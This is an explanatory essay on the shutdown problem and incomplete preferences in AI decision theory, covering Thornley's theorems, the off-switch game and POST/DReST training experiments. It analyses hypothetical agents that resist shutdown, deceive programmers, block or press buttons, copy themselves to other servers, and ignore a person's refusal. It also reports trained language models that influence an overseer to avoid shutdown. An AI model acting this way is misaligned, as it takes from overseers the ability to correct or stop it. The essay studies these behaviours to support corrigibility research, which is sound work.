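The comparison with sunk costs seems weaker here than usual. People warn against sunk-cost reasoning because it leads them to choose what they like less, such as sitting through a bad film because the ticket was expensive. Thornley's agent uses the past only to decide between options when it prefers neither, so remembering what it refused doesn't lead it to choose something it likes less. This is one more reason to doubt that a capable AI would obey separability.

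Philosophers had defended incomplete agents on similar grounds without any reference to AI. In *Pick the sugar*, Seamus Bradley describes someone who can't compare a scuba diving holiday with a safari and faces a sequence of choices involving both. He argues that an agent with incomplete preferences can still choose rationally over time if we give up the usual simple link between what an agent prefers and what it may choose. Thornley's policy also gives up that link, since it forbids choosing A− even when the agent prefers no available option to it.

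One gap in the policy is that it only rules out options worse than those the agent has already turned down. Suppose the agent holds A and can get A+, the egg plus a dollar, only by first swapping A for B and then B for A+. An agent that keeps A follows the policy, because it had not already turned down anything better, but it misses the extra dollar.

### Petersen's rule

Sami Petersen closed this gap in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023), a LessWrong post that was not peer reviewed. Petersen wants an agent that never accepts a sure loss and never passes up a sure gain, even when its preferences would permit either. The proposed rule, Dynamic Strong Maximality, applies to whole plans rather than single trades and has two parts:

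- The agent drops every available plan that it likes less than another available plan. It also drops any plan that it likes exactly as much as one it has dropped.
- Of the plans that remain, it may follow any that was not already inferior when it looked ahead from an earlier point.

In Chang's pump, the agent starts with three plans, which end in A, B and A−. It drops the plan ending in A− because A is better. If it then swaps A for B and the trader offers A−, B and A− look equally acceptable at that moment, but the agent has already ruled out ending with A−, so it keeps B. With the improved egg, the plans end in A, B and A+, and the agent drops the plan of keeping A because A+ is better. It therefore makes the first swap, after which it may keep B or go on to A+.

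Petersen proves that an agent following the rule ends up only with outcomes that passed the test at the start. A plan that is acceptable at first stays acceptable, and nothing becomes acceptable later that wasn't before. This holds both when the agent knows exactly what will happen and when it has only probabilities. The proofs cover agents that keep re-planning and agents that reason backwards. For resolute agents, the result follows directly because they stick to their first plan. The agent's preferences must stay fixed and must not contain a cycle with a strict preference in it, but they don't have to be fully transitive. For agents that re-plan, the probability of an event must also not depend on what they intend to do after it.

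So some agents with incomplete preferences never foreseeably lose by having them, which refutes the claim that all such agents are exploitable. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite Thornley, Petersen and Bales, and argue that an agent can be rational without obeying expected utility theory. They suggest building tool-like AI systems whose preferences are consistent within a limited domain but fit no overall utility function. Petersen's theorems don't show that ordinary training would produce agents with incomplete preferences. Critics on the forums have argued that an agent with complete preferences could often do just as well and would be simpler.

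### Do the gaps survive in practice?

The main counter-reply is that an agent that avoids pumps in this way will end up behaving as if its preferences were complete. Petersen calls this trammelling. In Chang's pump, for example, the agent will always refuse A− after swapping the egg for the album, so anyone watching would think it prefers the album to A−.

Petersen answers that nothing changes along the way if the agent has foreseen every offer. The agent ruled out A− before its first move, because A was available, and it remained free to choose between A and B. Petersen compares it to a hungry and thirsty mule standing between hay and water. Once the mule starts walking, one can predict where it will stop, but it could have gone either way. Petersen presents this part as a conceptual argument, not a theorem.

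Further choices can reveal a remaining gap in the agent's preferences. Petersen gives an example in the comments under *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*. From A, A+ and B, the agent may pick either A+ or B, as would an agent with complete preferences that was indifferent between A+ and B. If the options are instead A+, B and an improved B+, the complete agent must take B+, because it prefers B+ to B and is indifferent between B and A+. The incomplete agent may still take A+. If it sometimes does, no single complete ranking explains its choices.

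The answer changes when offers come as a surprise. Suppose the agent chooses B over A, believing that no more offers will follow, and the trader then offers A−. Petersen extends the rule so that the agent also considers what it could have had in the earlier problem. It will then refuse A−, even though the new problem contains only B and A− and it prefers neither. Here its memory does settle a choice that its preferences leave open. This happens less often the further ahead the agent can see.

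Petersen proves limits on the effect. If the surprise only reveals new routes to outcomes the agent already knew about, no gap closes. If it reveals new outcomes, some gaps may close, but others always remain. Imagine an agent that collects coins in three currencies and can compare two sums only if they are in the same currency. However many surprises it meets, it will always be free to choose between the best sums in each of the three. (These results assume that no chance events are involved.)

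The second limit applies to a narrow set of agents. The proof assumes that if the agent can compare X with Y and Y with Z, it can also compare X with Z. Ordinary preference gaps don't satisfy this assumption. Someone torn between the egg and the album would presumably prefer the egg plus a million dollars to either, so they can compare each with that third option but not with each other. The proof therefore covers only agents that would not trade one kind of good for another, however much of it they were offered, and most human gaps aren't so absolute. Another of Petersen's results drops the assumption but requires that no outcome be better than the ones on offer, which will rarely be true of an agent that always wants another dollar.

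### Planning under uncertainty

Chance raises a harder problem, because the agent needs some way to rank lotteries over options that it can't compare. In a standard version of the puzzle, a coin toss decides which of two closed boxes holds the egg and which holds the album, and someone then adds a dollar to the left box. Whichever way the coin landed, the agent has no preference between the contents of the two boxes, so one principle permits it to take the right box. Another principle requires it to take the left box, which offers the same chances of egg and album plus a dollar. Tomi Francis and Gustafsson argue for taking the left box in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, a 2025 article in *Analysis*.

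Petersen's agent would also take the left box. Its preferences are compatible with many complete rankings, and it counts one lottery as better than another if all those rankings place it higher. They all place the left box higher because of the extra dollar.

This way of ranking lotteries also supports the strongest version of the charge that gaps vanish. Suppose an AI funds schools and clinics. It values every school the same and every clinic the same, but has no exchange rate between the two. If a coin lands heads, it can give up 1 school to get 10 clinics, and if the coin lands tails, it can give up 1 clinic to get 10 schools. Taken alone, neither swap is better or worse than staying put. But planning to accept whichever swap comes up yields on average 4.5 more schools and 4.5 more clinics than planning to refuse both, so it comes out ahead on every compatible ranking. Petersen's rule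 therefore forbids the agent to plan on refusing both.

The AI may still plan to accept only one of the swaps. If it accepts only on heads, it behaves as if a clinic were worth at least ten schools, and if it accepts only on tails, as if a school were worth at least ten clinics. If it accepts both, it behaves as if the rate were somewhere in between. Each permitted plan is one that an agent with complete preferences and some fixed exchange rate would follow, because the AI can foresee chances to trade at very different rates. If both swaps were one for one, refusing both would remain acceptable.

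Wentworth raised an objection of this kind in the comments on Petersen's post. He pictured an incomplete agent as a committee whose members would bargain across different circumstances. He also objected that Petersen's rule closes all the gaps in the agent's preferences at the beginning, when the agent settles on a plan, instead of preventing them from closing. Petersen replied that we can't attribute any one complete ranking to the agent in advance, because several plans are still acceptable at that point and the agent might choose a different one next time.

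Both seem to be right. An observer who doesn't know which plan the agent has picked can't predict its choices from a single utility function. But once an agent that sees far enough ahead has picked a plan, its behaviour may be hard to distinguish from that of an expected utility maximiser. The second point matters more for predicting what one powerful AI will do over its lifetime.

Another commenter raised a case where the agent can reach A+ only by way of B. To avoid missing a sure gain, the agent must swap A for B, even though it doesn't prefer B to A. Petersen replied that the agent may end up with either A+ or B, and that neither result is required. That is true, but the first swap is still required. A gap between two options therefore doesn't make a far-sighted agent reluctant to move from one to the other when the move lets it reach something better than the first. Thornley hopes to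 use gaps to make an AI accept being shut down, and Petersen agrees that this would take further conditions on how the agent chooses.

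## Do ordinary rationality assumptions make an AI resist shutdown?

The shutdown problem is how to design an agent that shuts down when told to, doesn't try to prevent or cause the order, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. The difficulty is making an agent that is useful and also lets people turn it off. Omohundro's chess robot pursues its goal competently, but it has a reason to stop people from unplugging it.

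### Why a shutdown button is hard to design

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, stated the problem in a paper for a workshop at an AI conference. They call an agent corrigible if it cooperates with its makers' attempts to correct it. Shutdown was their simplest test case, and they didn't expect anyone to solve the wider problem by fitting machines with buttons. They looked for a utility function that would meet five conditions:

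- The agent shuts down if someone presses the button.
- It has no incentive to stop people from pressing the button.
- It has no incentive to press the button itself or to get someone else to press it.
- It builds other agents only if they obey shutdown commands too.
- Otherwise, it maximises the utility function that its programmers wrote for its normal work.

The obvious approach is to give the agent its normal utility while nobody has pressed the button and a fixed utility for shutting down once somebody has, but that fixed utility is hard to choose. For example, suppose normal operation is worth 10 and there is a 50% chance that the programmers will press the button. The agent can cut that chance to 10% by deceiving them, which lowers the value of normal operation to 9. If shutting down is worth only 4, the expected utility of honesty is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 4 = 7 and that of deception is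 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × 4 = 8.5, so the agent deceives them.

If shutdown gives the agent 20, it would accept 1 less from normal operation to raise the chance of a press to 90%. Its expected payoff would then be 0.1 × 9 + 0.9 × 20 = 18.9, compared with 15 for doing nothing. An agent that can't reach the button might deliberately do harm so that people press it. Soares and colleagues prove a general version of both results. The payoff for shutdown has to be close to 10, the value of normal operation, to remove the incentives to cause and to prevent a press.

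That value changes as the agent's prospects change, so the shutdown payoff has to change with it. Soares and colleagues therefore examined utility indifference, a technique devised by their co-author Stuart Armstrong. It adjusts the shutdown payoff so that the agent always expects the same utility whether or not someone presses the button. Such an agent shuts down on command and won't give up anything to make a press more or less likely.

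The agent also won't give up any utility, however little, to make the machines it builds obey shutdown commands, because the adjustment makes up for any loss. And it has a strange reason to press its own button. Suppose it will get 10 units of utility if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails, so its expected utility from watching the toss is 5. If it builds a small arm that presses the button on tails, the button stays unpressed only on heads. Its expected utility with the button unpressed is then 10, and the adjustment gives it 10 on tails as well, so it builds the arm.

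All of this concerns expected utility maximisers. A capable AI may not be one, so the problem might seem to depend on a doubtful assumption.

### The First Theorem

Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, a peer-reviewed article in *Philosophical Studies*, shows that much weaker assumptions lead to a similar problem. He considers an agent that shuts down immediately if someone presses a button and otherwise carries on. The agent can leave the button alone, try to prevent anyone from pressing it, or try to cause someone to press it. Its choice affects only the chance of a press, not what happens afterwards, and it gives up nothing by interfering.

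The agent has preferences over trajectories (whole courses of states and actions up to shutdown) and over lotteries between them, with probabilities that reflect its own beliefs. The First Theorem makes six assumptions about these preferences:

- Option set independence: whether the agent prefers X to Y doesn't depend on what else is available.
- Transitivity, in a form that covers indifference as well as preference.
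- Better chances: it prefers X to Y exactly when it prefers a higher chance of X, with Y otherwise, to a lower one.
- Indifference between indifference-shifted lotteries: if it is indifferent between two things, it doesn't mind moving probability from one to the other.
- Backward induction: it predicts what it would do or get at the next step, and judges its present options accordingly.
- Indifference to attempted button manipulation: it is indifferent between two trajectories that differ only in whether it tried to interfere with the button.

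Given these assumptions, an agent that prefers staying on to shutting down will reliably try to prevent the shutdown button from being pressed, and one that prefers shutting down will reliably try to get it pressed.

To see why, imagine an agent that collects facts. It has 100, expects to find only one more if it keeps running, and slightly prefers 101 facts to 100. Suppose the chance that someone presses its shutdown button is 50% if it leaves the button alone, 10% if it tries to prevent a press, and 90% if it tries to cause one. The agent doesn't care in itself whether it has interfered with the button, so it values a given number of facts the same either way. Looking one step ahead, it sees that it has a 90% chance of 101 facts if it blocks the button, 50% if it leaves the button alone, and 10% if it tries to cause a press. Because it prefers 101 facts to 100, it prefers the option with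 the best chance of 101, so it blocks the button even though it expects to gain at most one fact.

The size of the preference doesn't matter, because the agent loses nothing by blocking the button. The proof doesn't need utility numbers or assume completeness, so an agent with gaps in its preferences will still interfere whenever it prefers one result of the button to the other. The theorem doesn't imply that an agent with no preference between staying on and shutting down will interfere, so the next question is whether such an agent could be useful.

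### Why useful agents care how long they run

The Second Theorem adds completeness to option set independence and transitivity. If an agent that satisfies all three has no preference between X and Y, it must be indifferent between them. So if it prefers some option Z to X, it also prefers Z to Y, and if it prefers X to Z, it also prefers Y to Z.

Thornley applies this to an agent that can find between 0 and 5 facts in either a short trajectory or a long one. To be useful, it should prefer more facts to fewer when the length is the same. Suppose it is indifferent between 3 facts in a short trajectory and 2 in a long one. It must then prefer 4 facts in a short trajectory to 2 in a long one, and 2 in a long one to 2 in a short one. The agent can therefore lack a preference between a given short trajectory and at most one long one. Of the 36 pairs of a short and a long trajectory, it can lack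 a preference in at most 6, so it must have one in at least 30. By the First Theorem, it will interfere with the button in many situations where it chooses between trajectories like these.

The argument works only if the agent's preferences are complete, and an agent can have incomplete preferences without foreseeably being worse off because of them. Thornley was already exploring a solution that drops completeness, and he later developed it into POST, the condition that an agent has no preference between trajectories of different lengths.

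### Patience

In reality, interfering takes time and effort, so an agent with only a slight preference for staying on might not do it. The Third Theorem addresses this by comparing what an agent gets earlier with what it gets later. It assumes option set independence, transitivity and completeness, and also that the agent cares only about when the button stops it and how well it does at each step.

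Suppose the agent would rather find no facts today and 101 tomorrow than 50 today and none tomorrow. A useful researcher should be at least that patient. Suppose also that it doesn't mind whether it shuts down before or after a day on which it finds nothing. Then finding 50 facts today and shutting down overnight is just as good to it as finding 50 today and none tomorrow. So it prefers finding nothing today and 101 facts tomorrow to finding 50 today and shutting down overnight, which means it would give up a whole day's work to run for a second day.

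In general, whenever an agent is willing to give up something now for more later, it is also willing to give up something now either to avoid or to cause a later shutdown. The more patient it is, the more it will give up.

This suggests building impatient agents. An agent that valued tomorrow's facts at 40% of today's would count 101 facts tomorrow as 40.4 today, so it wouldn't give up 50 facts to keep running. But it would still give up 40, and it would be a worse researcher because it would rather find 50 facts today than 101 tomorrow. At 10%, it would give up only 10 facts to avoid shutdown, but it would choose 11 facts today over 101 tomorrow. Thornley considers impatience a promising approach despite this trade-off. He thinks the main question is whether people can ensure that interfering with shutdown always requires the agent to give up more than it is willing to. The theorem doesn't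 settle this, because it covers only how much the agent is willing to give up, not how much it would have to give up to block a shutdown button.

### Can training make an agent leave the button alone?

The theorems imply that an agent can be safe only if it violates at least one of their assumptions, many of which are hard to give up. An agent that violated backward induction, for example, couldn't think even one step ahead. The most natural assumption to drop is indifference to button manipulation, since developers could try to train the agent to dislike interfering with the button.

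Thornley doubts that this would give enough assurance. Developers might lower an agent's reward whenever it blocks someone's way to the button, until it always lets the person through. The agent may have learned not to manipulate the button, or only not to stand in the way. In the second case, it could still hide its behaviour, argue misleadingly against pressing, make threats, build a decoy button or make copies of itself that ignore the button. Developers could train against each of these, but "manipulating the button" has no simple definition, so the agent might learn to avoid a list of specific behaviours without learning to avoid manipulation in general.

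The dislike might also be too weak. An agent that never interferes during training might later get an opportunity far bigger than any it had seen, which might outweigh its dislike. Patience makes both problems worse, because a patient agent will give up more to find a method that it wasn't trained against.

This is a good argument that nobody could currently be sure the training had worked, which is all Thornley claims. It doesn't show that the training would probably fail.

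### What a request to stop changes

In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, a June preprint, Thorstad (2026) accepts the First Theorem for the sake of argument but denies that it covers the cases people fear most. He focuses on what he calls the catastrophic shutdown problem, which is to design a competent agent that will stop when asked, and won't try to prevent the request, when its actions would lead to human extinction or a comparable permanent disaster. He drops the requirement that the agent must not cause its own shutdown, because an agent about to cause a catastrophe perhaps should shut itself down.

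In Thornley's setting, nobody has asked the agent to do anything. Thorstad compares the agent to his dog, which would rather eat something disgusting on a walk than leave it, but prefers to drop it once told to. To allow for preferences that change in response to a request, he adds an earlier step to the model in which a person may ask the agent to shut down.

The request can change the agent's beliefs. Suppose, for illustration, that the agent values staying on 1 unit more than shutting down, before counting the risk of a catastrophe if it stays on. It would count the catastrophe as a loss of 1,000 units. If it thinks the risk is 1 in 10,000, the expected loss is 0.1, so it prefers to stay on. If an urgent request makes it raise its estimate to 1 in 100, the expected loss is 10, so it prefers to shut down. This is compatible with the First Theorem, which predicts that the agent will now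 try to cause a press.

The request also becomes part of the trajectory, so an agent that respects people's wishes isn't indifferent between obeying it and ignoring it. The agent therefore violates indifference to button manipulation, even if nobody trained it to dislike touching buttons. Thorstad argues that developers would need to instill that dislike only if the agent were already disposed to cause catastrophes and refuse to stop.

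Both effects require the agent to care about people or about the disaster. An agent that cares about neither learns from the request only that someone is about to press the button. If its estimate of the chance of a press rises from 50% to 95%, blocking becomes more useful, because reducing that chance to 10% now lowers it by 85 percentage points instead of 40. Thorstad says that people who worry that AI will resist shutdown could assume it will be largely indifferent to human wishes, but would then have to defend that assumption. Thornley argued only that it is hard to make agents that always do what people want. Thorstad points out that an agent can fall short of that without being willing to cause a catastrophe after an emphatic warning.

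He is right that the theorems alone don't show that catastrophes would be hard to stop. They describe how an agent acts on its preferences, and the danger depends on what those preferences are. But his reply works best for accidents, where a warning helps because the agent neither foresees nor wants the disaster it is about to cause. An agent that already expects the disaster and doesn't mind it has no reason to stop when warned. In his model, the person also decides whether to make the request before the agent acts. An agent that hides its plans might never receive a request, and the difficulty of training against every form of manipulation remains in that case.

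### The off-switch game

Ten years earlier, AI researchers had built a model of how someone's attempt to switch off a machine could give it a reason to accept shutdown. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, which appeared at a peer-reviewed AI conference in 2017, describe a robot whose only aim is to do what is best for a particular person. It doesn't know exactly what she wants. It is considering an action that would give her utility U, which might be positive or negative, and it has three options:

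- Act without asking, for example by disabling its off switch first. She gets U.
- Switch itself off. She gets 0.
- Tell her its plan and let her decide. She gets U if she approves and 0 if she switches it off.

If she is rational, she will approve when U is positive and switch the robot off when it is negative. Asking is therefore worth the average of U with every negative value replaced by 0, which is at least as much as the robot would get by acting without asking or by switching itself off. If the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative, asking is strictly better.

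*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth 2025) illustrates this with an example by Stuart Russell, a co-author of the game. Rob, an AI assistant, is considering booking an expensive hotel for Alice. He thinks her utility from the booking is equally likely to be anywhere between −40 and 60, so booking without asking is worth 10 on average. If he asks, there is a 60% chance that she approves, with an average utility of 30, and a 40% chance that she refuses, with a utility of 0. Asking is worth 0.6 × 30 = 18 on average, so he asks.

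This doesn't contradict Thornley's First Theorem, because his setting assumes that interfering with the button affects only the chance of a press. Rob's interference would also change the expected value of staying on. Bookings that Alice has approved are worth 30 on average, while bookings made without consulting her are worth 10. Rob has a reason to leave the off switch alone because he can learn about his own goal from whether she uses it. He would learn nothing from a random power failure, such as one caused by lightning, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that he would have no incentive to leave the decision to chance.

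People also make mistakes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't offer the child a big red off switch. They model a person who usually chooses correctly but is more likely to make a mistake when little is at stake. If the robot's beliefs about U form a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², the advantage of asking is

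Δ = σ² × E[π′(U)] − |μ| × Pr(C).

Here π(U) is the chance that she lets the robot go ahead, and π′(U) is how steeply this chance rises as the action gets better for her. Pr(C) is the chance that she overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is large when the robot is uncertain and her decisions depend closely on what is good for her. The second term is what the robot would expect to lose if she overruled it at random. A robot that is confident and regards her as erratic will therefore act without asking. If it is certain what she wants, asking is optimal only if she never makes a mistake. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) likewise finds that when the person is imperfectly rational, the robot will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain.

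Designers can't solve this by making the robot as uncertain as possible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a robot with more uncertainty than its evidence justifies is less useful, and that the loss grows when it has more actions to choose from. They also assumed that the person's decision is the robot's only source of information. A robot with other sources might disable the switch, find out what the person wants another way, and then decide for itself.

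### When an uncertain AI doesn't defer

Neth argues in the peer-reviewed journal *Philosophical Studies* that the result depends on strong assumptions about how the robot reasons. One is that the robot can never expect learning to make it worse off. The statistician I. J. Good proved this in 1967 for agents that maximise expected utility, get the information for free and are certain that they will revise their probabilities by conditionalisation, the standard rule.

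Agents that give extra weight to the worst case sometimes prefer not to learn, because evidence can mislead. So do some agents that work with ranges of probabilities. Even an expected utility maximiser may have reason to refuse free information if it thinks it might revise its beliefs wrongly. A realistic AI should think it might, because exact conditionalisation takes too much computation in general. The guarantee of deference holds for expected utility maximisers, so doubts about the coherence claim also weaken this proposal for making AI safe.

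Neth shows only that the imperfect reviser would refuse to learn in at least one situation, which might be rare. But Russell presented the off-switch game as a step towards provably beneficial AI, and a single exception would invalidate such a proof.

The other problem is that Alice's answer may not reflect what she wants. Rob might mishear her, or she might be lying or deceiving herself. Suppose he is now more confident and thinks her utility is somewhere between −10 and 90. There is a 90% chance that she wants the hotel, with an average utility of 45, and a 10% chance that she doesn't, with an average of −5. Booking without asking is worth 40. If her answer is always right, asking is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5. If it is wrong with probability ε, asking is worth

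0.9 × (1 − ε) × 45 − 0.1 × ε × 5 = 40.5 − 41ε.

This is less than 40 once ε exceeds about 1.2%, and then Rob books without asking. He still doesn't mind hearing her answer, as long as he can ignore it. If the error rate is 2% and she refuses, he thinks there is about a 16% chance that she wants the hotel. Booking is still worth about 2.8 on average, so he books it anyway.

A less confident Rob will still ask even if her answers are wrong much more often. With the original range of −40 to 60, by the same calculation, asking is worth 18 − 26ε and booking is worth 10, so he asks unless her answers are wrong more than about 31% of the time.

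Neth accepts that Rob is right not to ask if his confidence is justified, but points out that the game was meant to spare designers from having to specify correctly what people want. If deference depends on Rob's starting beliefs about what people want, designers have to get those beliefs right instead, which is presumably just as hard. Soares and colleagues raised a related worry in 2015. Suppose programmers tell an agent to maximise people's inner satisfaction and leave it uncertain what produces satisfaction. It will try to find out whether opiates or stimulants work better, but it will still resist when the programmers try to switch it off to stop it drugging people.

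Making Rob ignore the possibility of misleading answers isn't a good solution either, because an AI that doesn't know people lie would do badly at many tasks. Neth concludes that designers face a dilemma, because the strong assumptions that let them prove an AI will defer may not hold for real systems, while weaker assumptions don't let them prove much. He grants that an AI might still defer most of the time, but sees no good reason to think failures would be extremely rare, and even one could be irreversible.

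The same calculation shows how much Thorstad's belief-changing request can achieve. Suppose an agent thinks its plan has a 99% chance of being worth 45 and a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe that it values at −1,000. Acting without asking has an expected value of about 34.6. Asking has an expected value of about 44.6 − 54.6ε, where ε is the rate at which people answer wrongly. The agent will ask, and accept the answer, unless people are wrong more than about 18% of the time. If it thinks the chance of catastrophe is one in a million, it will act without asking once people's error rate exceeds about 0.002%. If it doesn't regard the catastrophe as a loss, it has no reason to ask. All three agents could satisfy every axiom of expected utility theory.

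## Would an AI with incomplete preferences accept shutdown and still be useful?

Thornley's argument that useful agents will often interfere with their shutdown buttons applies only to agents with complete preferences. An agent with gaps in its preferences might leave the button alone. Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, a preprint that he last revised in July 2026, builds a design on this idea. He proposes to train agents to satisfy a condition called Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories, or POST. It has two parts:

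- The agent has preferences between many pairs of trajectories of the same length.
- The agent has no preference between any two trajectories of different lengths.

For example, a POST agent that collects facts would rather find 4 facts than 3 if both runs last one day, or if both last two days. But it has no preference between runs of different lengths, such as 4 facts in one day and 1 fact in two days, or 1 fact in one day and 4 in two. An agent with complete preferences would have to prefer one option in most such pairs.

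In *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024) define preference only in terms of behaviour. On their definition, an agent prefers X to Y if it would always choose X over Y, and lacks a preference between them if it would sometimes choose X and sometimes Y.

### From POST to neutrality

POST covers choices in which the agent knows which trajectory each option leads to. In the real world an agent never knows exactly how long it will run, so it chooses between lotteries over trajectories. Thornley wants the agent to be neutral in these choices, meaning that it never gives up anything to shift probability from one length of run to another. More exactly, when two lotteries give some chance to all the same lengths, the agent reliably chooses the first if it likes it at least as much as the second for every length and more for at least one.

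Suppose the fact collector thinks there is a 50% chance that someone will press its button tonight. It will have 100 facts by then, and 200 if it also runs through tomorrow. Disabling the button would cut the chance of a press to 10% but leave it with 5 fewer facts however long it ran. An agent that maximised the expected number of facts would disable the button, because that would raise the expected number from 150 to 185. A neutral agent compares 100 facts with 95 for the short run and 200 with 195 for the long one, and both comparisons favour leaving the button alone.

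Thornley proves that POST and some further conditions imply a stronger property, Neutrality+. Roughly, the agent maximises expected utility while treating the probability of each length as fixed, as if it were certain that it couldn't affect how long it runs. The argument in Thornley and colleagues for why such an agent would accept shutdown relies on conditions including these:

- If the agent has no preference between two lotteries, it dislikes paying to shift probability from one to the other.
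- The agent never chooses an option that it likes less than another available one, and it chooses at random among the rest.
- Resisting shutdown is costly. For every way of resisting, the agent could allow shutdown instead, with the same possible lengths of run, and do at least as well for each length and better for some.

Thornley and colleagues defend the condition on costly shifts by comparing an agent that violates it to someone who freely decides to settle a choice by tossing a coin, then pays to bias the coin. That person is defeating their own purpose. An agent would be doing much the same if it chose at random between short and long runs when it could pick either without giving anything up, but gave something up to change the odds when it couldn't. They expect training to remove such behaviour, though they call the full argument "somewhat speculative".

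### Where the argument could fail

The comparison seems weaker than they suggest. The person with the coin could have picked a side without paying, so paying to bias it is a waste. An agent that spends resources to influence its shutdown isn't wasteful in this sense if it has never had a way to do so without spending them.

Petersen's rule for agents with gaps would permit the fact collector to disable its button. Some complete rankings that fit its preferences put long runs far above short ones and favour disabling the button, while others put short runs above long ones and favour leaving it alone. Neither option is worse under every such ranking, so the agent may choose either. An agent could therefore satisfy POST, follow a rule that protects it from money pumps, and still accept a loss to stay on. Any reluctance to accept such losses has to come from somewhere else, such as its training.

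An agent might also choose randomly between lengths during training because it has learned to like even odds, rather than because it has no preference between them. Both kinds of agent would behave the same way in training, but one that liked even odds would give something up to lower a 90% chance of shutdown to 50%.

It also matters that resisting shutdown takes time or effort. In the setting of Thornley's First Theorem, interfering with the button takes neither, so a POST agent would choose at random and interfere some of the time. Thornley can reply that disabling a button always takes at least a little time and effort. But some actions that make shutdown harder also help with the agent's work. An agent that copied itself to a second server might get more done in a run of any length, so a neutral agent would have a reason to do it. Neutrality removes the motive to resist shutdown in order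 to run longer, but an agent may have other reasons to make itself hard to stop.

### Training an agent to vary its run length

The training method is called Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories, or DReST. The agent plays the same small game many times in a row, and each time it can choose between a shorter and a longer run. The more often it has already chosen a given length in the series, the less reward it gets for choosing that length again. In a game where the agent collects coins, the reward for a coin is

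λ^(N − (i − 1)/k) × c/m.

Here *c* is the value of the coin and *m* is the most the agent could have collected in a run of the length it chose. *i* is the number of the current round, *k* is the number of available lengths, and *N* is the number of earlier rounds in the series that had the chosen length. The constant λ lies between 0 and 1.

Suppose λ is 0.9, there are two run lengths, and the agent is in its eleventh round after choosing the long run eight times and the short run twice. The multiplier is 0.9³, or about 0.73, for another long run and 0.9⁻³, or about 1.37, for a short run, so the agent would do better to choose the short run. But it can't tell which round it is in or what it did before, so it can't deliberately alternate. Thornley and colleagues prove that the best policy is to choose each length with equal probability and then collect as much as possible in the time available.

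They score agents on two measures. Neutrality is the Shannon entropy, a standard measure of randomness, of the agent's choice of length:

Neutrality = −Σₗ Pr(*L* = *l*) × log₂ Pr(*L* = *l*).

Usefulness is the average share of the available coins that the agent collects, given the length it has chosen:

Usefulness = Σₗ Pr(*L* = *l*) × E(*C* | *L* = *l*) / max E(*C* | *L* = *l*).

*L* is the length of the run and *C* is the total value of the coins collected, with a small discount for collecting them later.

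*Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen, Garland and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up that Thornley co-wrote, uses a gridworld small enough to work through by hand. A gridworld is a simple game in which an agent moves between squares. This one ends after two moves unless the agent steps on a button that adds a third. The best the agent can do is collect a coin worth 2 in a two-move game or a coin worth 4 in a three-move game.

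Consider a policy that presses the button 75% of the time and always gets the larger coin when it does. When it doesn't press, it gets the smaller coin 80% of the time, for an average of 1.6. Ignoring the discount, its neutrality is −(0.75 × log₂ 0.75 + 0.25 × log₂ 0.25) ≈ 0.81, and its usefulness is 0.75 × 4/4 + 0.25 × 1.6/2 = 0.95. Two other policies are worth comparing with it:

| Policy | Neutrality | Usefulness | Average coin value |
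|---|---|---|---|
| Always press, then take the larger coin | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Press 75% of the time, sometimes miss the smaller coin | 0.81 | 0.95 | 3.4 |
| Press half the time, always take the best coin | 1 | 1 | 3 |

DReST rewards the last policy most, although that policy collects the fewest coins. Thornley and colleagues chose this definition of usefulness because scoring agents by average coins would favor one that always presses the button and so prefers longer runs.

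### What the experiments found

Thornley and colleagues published the first experiments in 2025 in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, a peer-reviewed journal. Each agent was a simple table of probabilities for every move in every situation, with no neural network. In the main gridworld, a run lasted four moves, or eight if the agent pressed a button, and there were coins worth 1, 2 and 3. The researchers trained ten agents with DReST and ten with a plain reward for coins, each for 131,072 rounds.

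The plain agents learned to press the button almost every time and take the coin worth 3. The DReST agents pressed it about half the time, then took the 3 if they had pressed and the 2 if they hadn't. The DReST agents averaged 0.99 for neutrality and 0.90 for usefulness, compared with 0.20 and 0.94 for the plain agents. They also learned to collect coins about as quickly as the plain agents. The researchers repeated the training in eight other gridworlds, but they tested each agent in the gridworld where it had been trained, so the results don't show whether the behaviour carries over to new situations.

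Another difficulty is that the DReST formula divides by *m*, the most that the agent could have earned, which nobody will know for a complicated real-world task. To see how much this matters, Thornley and colleagues left out the division and varied the value of one coin while keeping the other at 1. Neutrality stayed above 0.5 as long as the first coin was worth between 0.1 and 10. This range is wide, but 0.5 is a weak standard, because an agent that chooses the same length 89% of the time meets it. They argue that any real randomness is enough, since an agent that chooses randomly, even with unequal odds, would still defeat its own purpose by using resources to make those odds more unequal.

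Cullen and colleagues tested agents on gridworlds that the agents had not seen in training. Their paper is an April preprint, and the machine-learning conference ICLR lists *Towards Shutdownable Agents* on its 2026 site. They trained neural networks for 100 million steps with two standard reinforcement learning methods, PPO and A2C. On the new gridworlds, the DReST agents scored about 0.75 (PPO) and 0.77 (A2C) for neutrality, and the plain agents scored 0. The DReST agents were also more useful, scoring 0.74 with both methods, compared with 0.67 and 0.64 for the plain agents. The plain agents had done better on the training gridworlds. Cullen and colleagues suspect that choosing at random kept the DReST agents from memorising the training set.

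They also trained a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, on descriptions of similar games. On 1,000 new prompts, the model chose the best short option 564 times and the best long option 436 times, and never chose a worse one. Another 100 prompts gave the model a chance to avoid shutdown by influencing a human overseer. A version trained with the plain reward did this 91% of the time, and the DReST version did it 47% of the time. That is a large drop, but an agent that resists shutdown nearly half the time isn't safe.

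In June, the team posted newer results on the forum LessWrong, also under the title *Towards Shutdownable Agents*. They trained two larger models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on 2,048 multiple-choice questions about ordinary tasks such as writing a policy memo. Each question offered a better and a worse result for both a short run and a long run. On new kinds of task, both models split their choices almost exactly evenly between the best short result and the best long result.

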